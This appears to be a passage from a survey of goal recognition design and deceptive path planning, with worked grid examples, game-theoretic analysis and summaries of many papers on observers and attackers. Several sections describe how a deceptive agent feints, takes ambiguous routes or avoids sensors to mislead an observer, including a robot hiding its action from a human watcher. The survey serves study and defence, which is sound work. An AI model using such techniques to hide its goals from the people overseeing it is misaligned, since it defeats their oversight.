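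A second program looks for moves to remove. It rejects any change that lengthens the shortest plan for a goal, and among equally good designs it prefers the one with the fewest changes. To save a lot of searching, it considers only moves on the two actors' current routes, because removing any other move would still let both actors take those routes and stay together for just as long. In the navigation problems Keren and colleagues tested, the search finished within half an hour 95 per cent of the time, but it found an improvement in only 21 per cent of problems. In the other three domains, the share ranged from 9 to 47 per cent. Improvements that lengthen nobody's journey, like the one in the airport, seem fairly uncommon.

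### Actors with moves to spare

A deceiver may be willing to take a longer route. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015) give actors a budget for detours. An actor with goal G may follow any plan whose cost exceeds that of an optimal plan for G by no more than the budget. The worst-case distinctiveness becomes the length of the longest action sequence that could begin such a plan for either of two goals.

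A larger budget can never lower this number. The actor can still use every plan it could before, so any sequence that fitted two goals still does. The extra plans may include longer sequences that fit two goals.

The table gives the worst-case distinctiveness of three versions of the two-goal grid. In the last version, the three cells above the start are closed, so the two sides of the grid connect only through the start.

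| Spare moves | Open grid | First step up blocked | Middle column closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

With two spare moves, an actor can get around the single barrier by stepping right, walking up three cells and stepping left. After these five moves, it is in the middle of the top row, two moves from either corner. The barrier therefore does not change how long such an actor can hide its goal. Keren and colleagues report the same limit for their example, where one barrier helps only if the budget is less than 2.

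Closing the whole column works much better. An actor that goes to the wrong side has to come back through the start, so with two spare moves it can only step aside and return. Passengers are no worse off than with the single barrier, since in both cases each corner is five moves away by four shortest routes. A designer that assumes efficient actors and prefers the fewest changes would choose the single barrier, which fails once an actor has two spare moves.

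*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) gives an airport example in which three barriers reduce the worst-case distinctiveness (the most moves a passenger can make before revealing their goal) from 6 to 0 for passengers with two spare moves. This seems to assume that passengers don't turn back, because a passenger could use both spare moves to step aside and return to the entrance without revealing their goal.

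The two designs differ so much because, in Masters and Sardina's formula, the last deceptive point lies further from the real goal when the two goals are further apart. The single barrier changes none of the distances in the formula, so a deceiver can still mislead a naive observer until it is two moves from its goal, though the shortest way to do so now takes seven moves instead of five. Closing the column raises the distance between the goals from 4 to 10, which moves the last deceptive point from two moves before the real goal to five, the start of the journey. Every step towards the real goal is then truthful. To make exaggeration harder, a designer therefore needs to lengthen the route between the goals, which doesn't in itself improve worst-case distinctiveness for efficient actors.

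The 2015 paper also considers *bounded deception*, in which only actors heading for one sensitive goal have a budget of spare moves and everybody else takes a shortest route. The deceiver uses its budget to follow somebody else's shortest route for as long as it can. In a 2020 survey also called *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas note that a passenger with four spare moves can walk all the way to the wrong gates before revealing their destination.

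In experiments with budgets of up to seven moves, worst-case distinctiveness rose steadily with the budget. With a budget of four moves and at most four removals, Keren and colleagues' redesign still improved 42 per cent of the navigation problems, by an average of 1.67 steps.

### What the measure leaves out

A strategic actor doesn't have a fixed budget for detours. It takes a detour when hiding its goal is worth the extra time. Ang and colleagues therefore argue that worst-case distinctiveness is the wrong measure for such an actor. A longer route may hide the goal, but it also gives the defender time to strengthen every target.

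The measure also counts a goal as recognised only once it is certain. A defender can make good use of a probability of 0.9, and may care more about one target than another. Au (2022), in *Extended Goal Recognition Design with First-Order Computation Tree Logic*, points out that if the routes to two goals share a long first part that nobody can change, that pair sets the worst case, and improvements for all the other goals don't count. Au suggests recognising a weaker condition, such as "one of these two goals", which is enough if there are guards for both.

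The single barrier shows how misleading worst-case distinctiveness can be against a strategic attacker. In the version of Ang and colleagues' game used earlier, the defender chooses a corner to protect before each move and earns 1 whenever it has chosen the real target. On the open grid, its guaranteed average was 3. With the barrier, worst-case distinctiveness is 0, which suggests that the defender has to guess only once, for an average of 4.5.

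But the attacker could toss a coin to decide which way to turn, walk up that side to the top row, and then head for its real target. The defender learns nothing about the target before its first five choices, which earn 2.5 on average. Half the time, the attacker then has two more moves, and the defender knows the target for both, so the average total is 3.5. The barrier still helps, because the defender can guarantee 3.25 by protecting the nearer corner with probability 7/12, and with certainty once the attacker is one move from a corner.

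### Designing the game

Ang and colleagues include the choice of barriers in the zero-sum game described earlier. Before the attacker sets off, the defender chooses up to K edges of the graph to block or penalise. The attacker can still cross a penalised edge, but loses an amount M, which the defender gains. If M is large enough, no rational attacker would cross, so the edge is effectively blocked.

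The original linear program had one constraint for each target θ and each move from a position s to a neighbour j. The new program adds a term to each:

V(θ, s) ≤ d + q · f(θ, s) + V(θ, j) + M · z(s, j)

Here z(s, j) is 1 if the defender penalises that move and 0 otherwise, and the defender can penalise at most K moves. As before, V is the payoff the defender can count on, f is the probability that it protects the real target, and d and q are the attacker's losses per step and per protected step. The penalty raises the limit on V, so the defender can count on more if the attacker makes that move. Because z must be a whole number, this is a *mixed-integer program*, which can take exponentially long to solve. Trying every combination of moves would also be slow, since a 6-by-6 grid has 120 one-way moves and 280,840 ways to choose three of them.

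For each move, Ang and colleagues' faster method takes the move probabilities from the dual of the linear program and adds them up over all targets, which gives the probability that an attacker of any type makes that move. A very small penalty on the move would raise the defender's payoff by the penalty times this probability. The method therefore penalises the move with the highest total, solves the linear program again, and repeats until it has used all K penalties.

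On the open two-goal grid, the attacker takes the same three steps up the middle column whatever its target, so each step has a total of 1 and the method would start with one of them. The estimate is accurate only for tiny penalties, because the attacker will take another route to avoid a large one. The method therefore solves the program again after each choice. When Ang and colleagues instead took the K moves with the highest totals in the original solution, the results were consistently much worse.

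The one worked example is a grid with two equally likely targets and three edges to penalise. Protecting the real target is worth 10 to the defender at each step, and each penalty is also 10.

| Design | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No penalties | 30.0 |
| Greedy method | 40.0 |
| Mixed-integer program | 43.3 |

The greedy method achieves three quarters of the possible gain here. It came closer to the optimum on average over 1,000 random 6-by-6 grids with two penalised edges. The exact method's running time grew exponentially with the number of targets, while the greedy method's grew slowly. But the greedy method became slower than the exact method when there were more edges to penalise, probably because it solves a new linear program for each edge.

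These payoffs don't show how much sooner the defender recognises the target, because they include any penalties the attacker chooses to incur. Ang and colleagues also didn't compare their designs with barriers chosen using worst-case distinctiveness, so the experiments don't show how much a designer gains by treating the attacker as strategic.

### Learning how people move

Most people are neither strategic attackers nor perfectly efficient. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) allows for actors that make up to a fixed number of poor choices. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) accepts any model that predicts what an actor will do, including one learned from recordings of people.

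One method starts with a large set of random layouts, 150,000 in one case. For each layout, a program computes the path the modelled actor would take to each goal and counts how many steps the paths share at the start. A neural network learns to predict this number from the layout. Because the network is differentiable, it can also estimate how changing a particular cell would affect the number. The method makes the most promising valid change and repeats, with a penalty that discourages too many changes. It can open blocked cells as well as block open ones.

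On 6-by-6 grids with efficient actors, the new method's designs were about as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it took 0.2 seconds instead of about 2. On 13-by-13 grids, neither exhaustive search nor Keren and colleagues' method finished any problem within an hour. The new method did better there than a greedy search, which made whichever single change looked best at each step.

Kasumba and colleagues then recruited 200 people to play navigation games and trained a model on their moves. The model correctly predicted 84 per cent of the next moves of people outside its training data, compared with 71 per cent for a model that assumed shortest routes. Another 200 people each played on one of four sets of 30 grids. One set was unchanged, and a different design method modified each of the others, making up to 20 changes per grid. On the grids designed with the learned model, people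 with different goals shared the fewest moves, and an ordinary Bayesian recognizer identified their goals most accurately.

This is good evidence that a realistic model of people improves a design meant for them. But the players had no reason to hide their goals, and the method assumes that people will keep behaving as they did in the recordings. It also compares only the paths that the model predicts, which leaves out most of the worst case that worst-case distinctiveness is meant to measure, since a deceiver could take a different path. Twenty changes is also a lot if the grids had 36 cells, as in the earlier games.

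### Who pays for the barriers

Keren and colleagues' rule that the shortest plan for each goal may not become longer only partly protects honest actors. On the two-goal grid, the single barrier leaves both journeys at five moves but reduces the number of shortest routes to each corner from ten to four, which could cause crowding. The rule also protects only people heading for a listed goal. Someone going to a kiosk in the middle of the top row would have to walk five cells instead of three, and closing the middle column would remove the kiosk altogether. Ang and colleagues limit the number of barriers but not the length of anyone's journey, and their game includes no honest travellers.

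A layout designed for efficient actors can also make an observer overconfident. On the open grid, one step to the right gives the right-hand corner a probability of 0.73 under the simplified formula with β at 0.5. With the barrier in place, an observer who trusts the design would treat the same step as proof. An attacker that wants the left corner can then turn right, draw the only guard to the wrong corner, and walk round the barrier in two extra moves. The observer is fooled because it still assumes, as the designer did, that actors are efficient. The barrier itself isn't the problem, since in Ang and colleagues' game a penalty can never lower the payoff the defender can guarantee. Opening a blocked cell, as Kasumba and colleagues' method sometimes does, is riskier because it can give a deceiver a new route.

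The same tools can help an actor hide. Calculating worst-case distinctiveness finds the longest ambiguous route, and the survey by Keren and colleagues notes that actors who want privacy can use this calculation to plan their journeys. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) presents a faster redesign method that works for many purposes, including keeping goals private. In the airport hall, the method removes four moves so that every passenger taking a shortest route has to walk four steps before revealing a destination. Whether this privacy is beneficial depends on who the observer is. Kasumba and colleagues warn that better models of human behaviour could also be used for unethical surveillance.

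Permanent barriers affect everyone who passes through, including people with nothing to hide. An observer could instead intervene only once someone is moving, as in *Active Goal Recognition Design*.

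## Observers who act to expose a hidden goal

An observer that waits until somebody is moving before it acts can avoid interfering with most travellers, but it has less time to respond. It can move to get a better view, change something so that the actor has to choose between goals, or start protecting the likely goals before it knows which one is real. All of these take time or effort, which the observer needs to weigh against the value of better evidence.

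### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose that an actor on the two-goal grid takes one of the ten shortest routes to its corner, each equally likely. The observer can't see the grid but can put a motion sensor in one cell. A sensor in the cell above the start would detect 60 per cent of actors and say nothing about their goals, because six of the ten routes to either corner pass through that cell. The cell to its right is also on six of the ten routes to the right-hand corner, but on none of the routes to the left. If a sensor there goes off, the actor wants the right-hand corner. If it stays silent,

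P(right | silence) = (0.5 · 0.4) / (0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 1) = 0.29

and the observer should guard the left corner. Its guard then goes to the correct corner 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the sensor. If guarding the correct corner is worth V, the observer should pay up to 0.3V for the sensor. In general,

value of a test = average payoff after seeing the result − payoff from acting now − cost of the test

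The guard has to wait until the actor's second move for this sensor's reading. If the delay reduces the guard's chance of arriving in time from 1 to f, then even with no other drawbacks the sensor is worth using only when 0.8f is more than 0.5, so f must be above 0.625.

A test can also change the observer's beliefs without being useful, because the observer would act the same way whatever the result. If the right-hand corner has a prior probability of 0.8, a silent sensor lowers it only to 0.62, so the guard goes to the right whether or not the sensor goes off.

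### Deciding when to look

In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) treat the observer's watching and its other work as one decision problem. They use a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for an agent that must act without seeing the whole state of the world. The actor's position and goal are hidden, so the observer keeps a probability for each combination of the two. At every step, it can work, look or act on its best guess.

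In one test, an actor walks along a corridor with 21 doors and waits at one of them for the observer to open it. The observer gains 10 for each step it works and loses 2 for each look, so looking instead of working leaves it 12 worse off. It gains 100 for opening the right door once the actor is there and loses 100 for any other attempt. The best policy is to work for the first few steps, because the observer learns little from an early look about which door the actor wants. The observer then looks once, and either opens the door or goes back to work for a while. In the other test, the actor visits four stations in a room, and the observer has to be at the last one to help.

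| Observer | Average return, corridor | Average return, room |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees the actor, free of charge | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Chooses when to look | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only helps the actor | 68.1 | 53.3 |

A few well-timed looks worked almost as well as constant, free observation. But the actor in both tests waits at its goal for help, so the observer loses little by looking late. The observer would have to look earlier against a thief who leaves as soon as the job is done.

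### What an empty view reveals

In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, the observer has no other work and only has to decide where to go and which way to face. It keeps a joint belief j(s, g), the probability that the actor is at position s and has goal g. At each step, it first predicts where the actor has moved:

predicted(s′, g) = sum over all positions s of P(s′ | s, g) · j(s, g)

It then corrects the prediction with what it sees:

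new j(s′, g) = α · P(o | s′, u) · predicted(s′, g)

Here o is the observation and u is the observer's position and direction. Summing j over all positions gives b(g), the probability of goal g. If the observer looks at an area and finds nobody, the probability of every position in that area drops to zero, and goals whose routes should have led the actor there become less likely. The silent sensor provides evidence in the same way.

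The observer chooses actions that lead to a high sum of b(g)² over all goals. This sum is the probability that the observer, under its own beliefs, expects to assign to the true goal. The sensor on the grid raises the sum from 0.50 to an average of 0.71.

Calculating the best action exactly would take too long, so the program uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. It simulates 100 possible futures, each time drawing the actor's goal and position at random from the current belief, and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far.

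The tests used grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, with 50 tasks for each combination of grid size and starting distance. Each task had three candidate goals, and the observer could see only a 5-by-5 area in front of it. The paper compared the tree search with three simpler observers. The first moved at random, and the second searched for the actor and then followed it. Both used an ordinary recognizer. The third, the greedy observer, used the joint belief but always moved towards the actor's most likely position. In the table, the first figure is convergence, the share of the episode remaining when the true goal's probability rose above 0.5 and stayed there. The figure in brackets is the share of tasks in which that probability was above 0.5 at the end.

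| Grid and starting distance | Random | Search and follow | Greedy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 cells | 0.12 (24%) | 0.26 (66%) | 0.35 (82%) | 0.39 (82%) |
| Small, 5 cells | 0.03 (12%) | 0.14 (46%) | 0.27 (76%) | 0.22 (70%) |
| Small, 7 cells | 0.03 (18%) | 0.09 (34%) | 0.24 (68%) | 0.21 (66%) |
| Large, 3 cells | 0.21 (28%) | 0.31 (54%) | 0.45 (80%) | 0.51 (86%) |
| Large, 5 cells | 0.09 (16%) | 0.12 (24%) | 0.31 (70%) | 0.30 (60%) |
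| Large, 10 cells | 0.06 (12%) | 0.08 (16%) | 0.22 (60%) | 0.12 (30%) |

The joint belief accounts for much of the improvement. Given the same observations, it did better than the ordinary recognizer in every configuration, because the ordinary recognizer gets no information when the actor is out of view. The case for planning ahead is weaker, since the tree search beat the greedy observer only when the actor started nearby. On large grids, the search looked only four steps ahead on average, too few to find an actor that starts ten cells away.

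*Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to actors with four different habits, which the observer has to infer along with the goal. A vision-language model trained on recordings predicted the actor's next move. Using all its predictions worsened convergence in all nine configurations, but using only the confident ones kept it within three percentage points of the original method.

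### Landmarks as tests

Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in a paper also called *Active Goal Recognition*, choose what to check by looking for *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. In their example, a terrorist is leaving a city by plane, train or bus, and the police have one roadblock and a drone. Every route to the airport passes the library, so being at the library is a landmark for the airport, but not for the train or bus station. The police send the drone to the library, and if it sees the terrorist there, they rule out both stations.

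Shvo and McIlraith's program looks for landmarks that belong to as few goals as possible, then asks a planner for a sequence of actions that lets the observer check one. An ordinary recognizer interprets the result. The observer can drop a goal either because the result *refutes* it, meaning that no plan for it, however inefficient, fits the observations, or because the result fails to *confirm* it, meaning that no optimal plan does. The program drops goals that aren't confirmed, which rules out more goals than refutation would but assumes that the actor takes an optimal route.

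One study compared active and passive observers in seven domains, with 15 problems in each. The active observer settled on the true goal earlier in every domain, with a larger share of the observations still to come. The smallest gain in that share was 5.5 percentage points, in the terrorist domain, and the largest was 21.8 points, in a domain about robots moving containers. These figures exclude the time needed to carry out the tests, and every simulated actor followed an optimal plan.

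Shvo and McIlraith also had to stop the observer from interfering. When the observer could change facts that the actor's plans depended on, the planner favored plans that stole keys or shut down servers, because making a goal impossible always eliminates it, while observing may reveal nothing.

### Making the actor choose

Sometimes an observer interferes deliberately to make an agent reveal its goal. *Active Goal Recognition Design*, by Gall, Ruml and Keren, gives the example of a toddler running towards a sand pit and a tall slide that lie in the same direction. If the caregiver steps into the middle of the path, the child has to go left or right. As in Keren and colleagues' designs, the observer must not lengthen the shortest route to any goal.

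The observer and the actor take turns, so the program can calculate whether the observer will reach a cell in time to block it. The program searches through sequences of moves, choosing the best move on the observer's turns and averaging over the possible moves on the actor's turns. The probability of each move by the actor is the share of its remaining optimal plans that start with that move. One measure of success is how much of the journey the actor has completed when its goal becomes certain.

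On the open two-goal grid, that share is 40 per cent on average. Blocking the first cell of the middle column before the actor sets off lowers it to 20 per cent. If the actor has already stepped up into the first cell, so that the observer can only block the second, the average is 32 per cent. Gall and colleagues tested only the program's running time, which grew exponentially with the number of moves it looked ahead.

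An observer can also provoke a reaction. In *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions*, Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues (2011) calculate how much each possible provocation should reduce the observer's uncertainty, averaged over the opponent's likely reactions. If even the best provocation would increase uncertainty, the observer may do better to wait. In 500 simulated scenarios, the observer assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.95 with provocation and 0.76 without. Early on, provocation sometimes strengthened a wrong guess, because the observer chooses provocations based on its current estimate of the opponent's goal.

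In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the observer publicly offers payments for certain actions, chosen so that different types of actor will behave differently. It weighs the cost of the payments against the uncertainty that remains about the actor's type. Wei and colleagues compare this to a teacher who designs an exam to separate strong students from weak ones. An actor may be able to fool the observer, just as a strong student can fail an exam on purpose, though a weak student can't easily do well.

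### Moving before the goal is certain

A defender that spends all its time gathering evidence may identify the goal too late to protect it. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) improves on an earlier method, *counterplanning*, in which the defender blocks one of the actor's landmarks, which are things the actor must achieve to reach its goal. For example, police might close a road that a terrorist has to use. In the earlier method, the defender stood still until it had found a suitable landmark.

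In each cycle of the new method, the police keep only the most likely goals and look for a landmark that these goals share and that the police can block in time. If there is one, they block it. Otherwise, they take one step towards the *centroid* of the places they might have to block, which is the position that requires the least travel, on average, to reach them. Places that matter for several goals count for more in this average.

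Pozanco and colleagues tested the method on 100 random problems in each of four domains. The table shows the share of problems in which the defender stopped the actor.

| Before finding a landmark to block, the defender | Police | Word building | Mars rover | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Moves at random | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Heads for a random goal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
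| Heads for the centroid | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Pozanco and colleagues conclude that moving at random is usually better than doing nothing, but in the rounded results, random movement stopped more actors in only one of the four domains. Heading for the centroid helped in all four.

### When the actor knows about the test

None of these methods allows for an actor that changes its behaviour to mislead the observer.

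| Work | What the observer does | How the actor responds |
|---|---|---|
| Amato and Baisero | Looks, or moves to see | Not at all |
| Shvo and McIlraith | Checks landmarks | Not at all |
| *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* and Zhang and colleagues | Moves to see | Not at all, because it is unaware of the observer |
| *Active Goal Recognition Design* | Blocks cells | Takes another route of the same length |
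| Bisson and colleagues | Provokes | Follows a script |
| Wei and colleagues | Offers payments | Takes the best offer for its type, without hiding its type |
| Pozanco and colleagues | Blocks landmarks | Keeps its original goal and plan |

On the two-goal grid, an actor that knows where the sensor is and wants the right-hand corner can take one of the four shortest routes that avoid it, so the observer learns nothing from the sensor's silence. An actor that wants the left corner can step onto the sensor and back, which adds two moves. If both types of actor do this and the observer still trusts the sensor, the guard goes to the wrong corner every time. An observer that recognized the deception could ignore the sensor and guess, but it would then have gained nothing from the sensor it paid for.

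An actor can also defeat the late block with two extra moves, the same number it needs to get round a permanent barrier. If an actor that wants the right-hand corner turns left at the closed cell, the program rules out that corner and stops, and the actor walks round in a total of seven moves. An observer that kept watching could lengthen this route by closing the top cell of the middle column just as the actor reached the top row. The actor would then have to go back down and round, for a total of 11 moves. An honest actor heading for the left corner would need no extra moves.

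A terrorist can mislead the police in the same way. In Pozanco and colleagues' example, the terrorist's first step north makes the bus and train stations the most likely goals, and the patrol car goes to block a road that leads to both. A terrorist who wanted to reach the airport could take that step first and then turn back. The paper leaves deceptive opponents to future work.

Shvo and McIlraith suggest that an observer may want to hide its own actions so that they don't influence the actor. This helps to some extent, because an actor that doesn't know where the sensor is can't plan a route around it. But it can still walk up the middle column, where no sensor can reveal which of the two corners the actor is heading for until the fourth of its five moves.

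Landmarks offer better protection, provided the observer uses them to rule goals out. Suppose the middle column above the start is closed, as in one of the earlier designs. The cell to the right of the start is now a landmark for the right corner, and the cell to the left is a landmark for the left corner. With a sensor in each cell, an actor can still cause a false alarm by stepping to one side and back, but it can't reach either corner without setting off the sensor on that side at least four moves before it arrives. A guard that can switch corners in fewer than four moves can therefore respond to every alarm and always arrive in time, without working out which corner the actor wants.

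## Whether deception aimed at a naive observer fools a strategic one

Deception planned for a naive observer can also fool a strategic one, depending on how often actors deceive and how they do it. Whether an observer expects deception matters when it has to commit early, as most observers do. A guard with time to respond to every alarm doesn't have to recognize a feint.

### Two roads

Suppose one road leads to goal A and another to goal B, with a link between them further on. The goals are equally likely. A share d of actors are deceivers, and a deceiver feints (starts on the wrong road) with probability f. Otherwise, actors take the direct road. The observer has one guard and must send it to A or B after the actor's first move.

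Among actors that want A, a share 1 − df start on A's road. Among those that want B, a share df do. If the observer knows d and f, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | first move towards A) = (1 − df) / ((1 − df) + df) = 1 − df

As long as df, the share of actors who feint, is below one half, an actor's apparent goal is still the more likely one. A strategic observer then sends its guard where a naive observer would, and every feint works. If a fifth of actors are deceivers and they always feint, the strategic observer can predict that its guard will go to the wrong goal a fifth of the time, but it can't tell which actors are feinting.

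Once df is above one half, the observer should guard the other goal.

| Share of deceivers (d) | How often they feint (f) | Probability of apparent goal | Guard goes to | Deceivers who avoid the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | Apparent goal | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | Apparent goal | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.52 | Apparent goal | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.48 | Other goal | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Other goal | 0% |

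In the last row, the first move reveals the goal as clearly as if everyone were honest. When d is 0.8, deceivers do best by feinting just under 62.5 per cent of the time, which keeps df just below one half. They can stay near that rate without coordinating, because each deceiver gains by feinting while df is below one half and by going straight once it is above.

The naive formula also leaves some room for doubt. With β at 0.5, if a step makes the route to one goal two moves longer, the formula gives the other goal a probability of 73 per cent. A strategic observer would hold the same belief if it expected 27 per cent of first moves to be feints. The naive observer's mistake is to keep this figure at 27 per cent however often actors feint.

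*Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) finds a similar limit in a game where each player tries to learn the other's plan. With some probability, a decoy signal replaces the true report, and the player who receives the signal can't tell whether it is real. When decoys get through often enough, players have to choose their decoy signals at random.

### Running the planner backwards

Most deceptive planners always return the same route for the same map and real goal, so an observer with a copy of the program can run it for each possible goal and compare the routes with the actor's moves. On the two-goal grid, a planner that always visits the decoy first sends the actor left only if the real goal is the right-hand corner, so the observer knows the goal after one move. A planner that goes up the middle column gives the same first three moves for both corners, so this method reveals nothing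 about the goal until the actor turns.

Anagha Kulkarni (not the Abhishek Kulkarni who worked on the hypergames described earlier), Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) acknowledge this weakness in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*. Their planner, designed for observers who see only part of what happens, looks for a *k-ambiguous* plan, which reaches the real goal but produces observations that fit at least k candidate goals. In one demonstration, a robot cook hides whether it is adding sugar or salt. It distracts the person watching by asking them to stir, then pours sugar from an unlabelled container. The person can tell only that the robot picked up and poured some ingredient.

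Kulkarni and colleagues say that such a plan hides the goal only if the observer has no access to how the program computes the plan. They suggest adding random noise to the estimates that guide the search. Noise makes the output vary, but it doesn't ensure that each goal is equally likely to produce what the observer sees. *Explicability?* (2018) describes a stricter standard, under which a secure planner must return the same plan whichever of the hidden goals is real.

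*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a randomised method with a guarantee. The program picks k candidate goals at random, making sure the real one is among them. It then picks one of the k at random and plans as if that were the real goal. This plan produces observations that fit all k goals. Finally, it finds a plan that produces the same observations but reaches the real goal, and the actor carries out this second plan.

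An observer that reruns the planner can at best discover which goal the program planned for, which is the real goal with probability 1/k. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that even an observer with unlimited computing power can't identify the real goal with a higher probability if the goals are independent. The limit also seems to require the k goals to be equally likely beforehand. If two goals fit the observations but one had a prior of 0.8, the observer could guess that one and be right 80 per cent of the time.

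With two goals, the randomised planner behaves as deceivers on the two roads do when df is exactly one half. It can do this until the end only if the observer's view is limited, because an observer that sees every step will eventually see the actor turn towards its goal.

### Naive players against equilibrium players

Rostobaya and colleagues also tested what happens when only one of the two players follows their equilibrium. They measure the effect of deception by the *value of information*, which is the share of the defence that the defender loses by not knowing the goal:

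value of information = (payoff if the goal were known − actual payoff) / payoff if the goal were known

On the map with the harbour and the airfield, the defender's average payoff would be 7.4 if it knew the goal, but is 5.8 in equilibrium. The value of information is therefore 1.6/7.4, or 22 per cent. The attacker wants this share to be high, and deception raises it only when it lowers the defender's payoff.

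The naive defender in these experiments uses the exponential formula with β = 1 and protects the goal it considers more probable. The table shows how both defenders did against the equilibrium attacker on the 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, where the goals have priors of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Defender | Attacker wants likelier goal | Attacker wants less likely goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
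| Naive | 8.33 | 15 | 11 |

The two defenders protect the goals very differently, yet the naive one's average is less than 4 per cent lower. The gap is small because the equilibrium attacker can make the defender's choices equally good, as it does on the link road in the harbour map. The naive defender would always protect the airfield there, but it would still average 5.8, the same as the other defender.

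Rostobaya and colleagues repeated the comparison on their larger random grids of 20 by 20 cells, with up to 40 per cent of the cells blocked. On the open grid, the naive defender took the same actions as the equilibrium defender and did equally well, so an equilibrium attacker is not a demanding test of a defender.

They also tested the equilibrium defender against two other attackers, which used Dragan and colleagues' method to plan routes meant to deceive a naive observer. One took exaggerated routes and the other took ambiguous ones. Both did worse than the equilibrium attacker, but no attacker can beat that one against this defence, so the more useful result is that ambiguity did better than exaggeration. The difference comes from attackers that want the less likely goal, because attackers that want the likelier goal lose the same amount by almost any route against this defence.

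### An attacker that exploits the naive defender

Rostobaya and colleagues do not report testing the naive defender against an attacker designed to exploit it, but the two-goal grid is small enough to work out the result by hand. The left corner again has a prior of 0.6, and each defender assigns one unit of defence after seeing each move. A defender that knew the goal would average 5 against an attacker on a shortest route. The table shows each defender's average payoff when attackers of both types use the same kind of route.

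| Attacker's route | Moves | Naive defender | Equilibrium defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways to the real goal's column, then up | 5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Up the middle column, then across | 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| One step towards the decoy, up that column, then across | 7 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| To the decoy corner, then across | 9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The third route deceives the naive defender best. After a single step to the side, the naive formula favours the decoy all the way up that column. If the attacker wants the left corner, the defender wastes its first four units on the right corner. The value of information is 48 per cent for this route, compared with 24 per cent for the route up the middle.

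Against the equilibrium defender, this feint works better than heading sideways towards the real goal at once, but worse than going up the middle. Compared with heading straight for the real goal, the feint lowers the defender's payoff by 2.4 if the defender is naive, but by only 0.4 if it plays the equilibrium strategy. Walking all the way to the decoy lowers the payoff by 1.0 for the naive defender and not at all for the equilibrium defender. Going up the middle, which keeps the goal ambiguous, retains most of its advantage, lowering the payoff by 1.2 for the naive defender and 0.8 for the equilibrium defender.

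If the equilibrium defender knew that every attacker took the third route, it could protect the opposite corner from the first move and collect all seven units. It gives up that gain to keep its guarantee.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) studies a game in which the observer gets a message from a potential deceiver, along with a detector's imperfect evidence of whether the message is deceptive. In one type of equilibrium, the observer's payoff stays the same even if the deceiver plays badly. The paper also shows that a better detector doesn't always leave the deceiver worse off, because the equilibrium changes with the detector's quality.

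An unsophisticated deceiver can also do well against an equilibrium opponent. In an example from *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, a defender hides which of two assets is real. Its equilibrium deception yields an average payoff of −16.68, 19 per cent better than the −20.6 it would get if the attacker knew the real asset. A defender that openly protects the real asset at every step also gets −16.68, as long as the attacker keeps playing its equilibrium strategy. But an attacker that noticed this could identify the asset after one observation, and the defender's payoff would fall to −20.6.

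### When the observer can block the way

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer that can place an obstacle in the actor's path rather than only assign protection. The observer chooses the location that adds most to the actor's expected cost, given its beliefs about the goal. However, it forms those beliefs by assuming the actor moves more or less efficiently, so its inference is still naive.

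Misleading the observer helps the actor only if it changes where the observer puts the obstacle. Suppose an actor is 10 moves from each of two goals, A and B. The observer can close either a gate that adds 6 moves to the route to A or one that adds 4 moves to the route to B. If the observer gives A a probability of p, closing A's gate adds 6p moves on average, and closing B's gate adds 4(1 − p). It therefore closes A's gate whenever p is above 0.4. An actor that wants A gains nothing by lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5, but saves 6 moves by lowering it to 0.39.

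Suttle and colleagues propose two measures for the actor to minimise. Write b(G) for the observer's belief in goal G, and J(i, G) for the cost of reaching G after intervention i. The first measure is the highest expected cost that the observer thinks it can impose:

maximum over interventions i of the sum over goals G of b(G) · J(i, G)

In the example, the first measure is lowest at p = 0.4, where closing either gate would add 2.4 moves on average. The second measure is J(i*, real goal), the actor's actual cost after i*, the intervention the observer would choose. For an actor that wants A, this cost is 16 when p is above 0.4 and 10 when p is below 0.4. The first measure leads to something like ambiguity and the second to something like exaggeration, but both depend on what the observer can do.

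The experiments compared the planner on two grid maps with older exaggeration and ambiguity planners, which assume an observer that only watches, and with a conservative planner, which ignores the observer's beliefs and prepares for the worst obstacle. Each actor followed its planned route until the observer intervened, then took the shortest remaining route.

The results depended on when the observer intervened. Each map had a *critical deception window*, a period when small movements strongly affected the observer's beliefs and an obstacle strongly affected the length of the journey.

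| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Critical window | Steps 1–5 | Steps 19–30 |
| Against older exaggeration planner | New planner better | New planner better |
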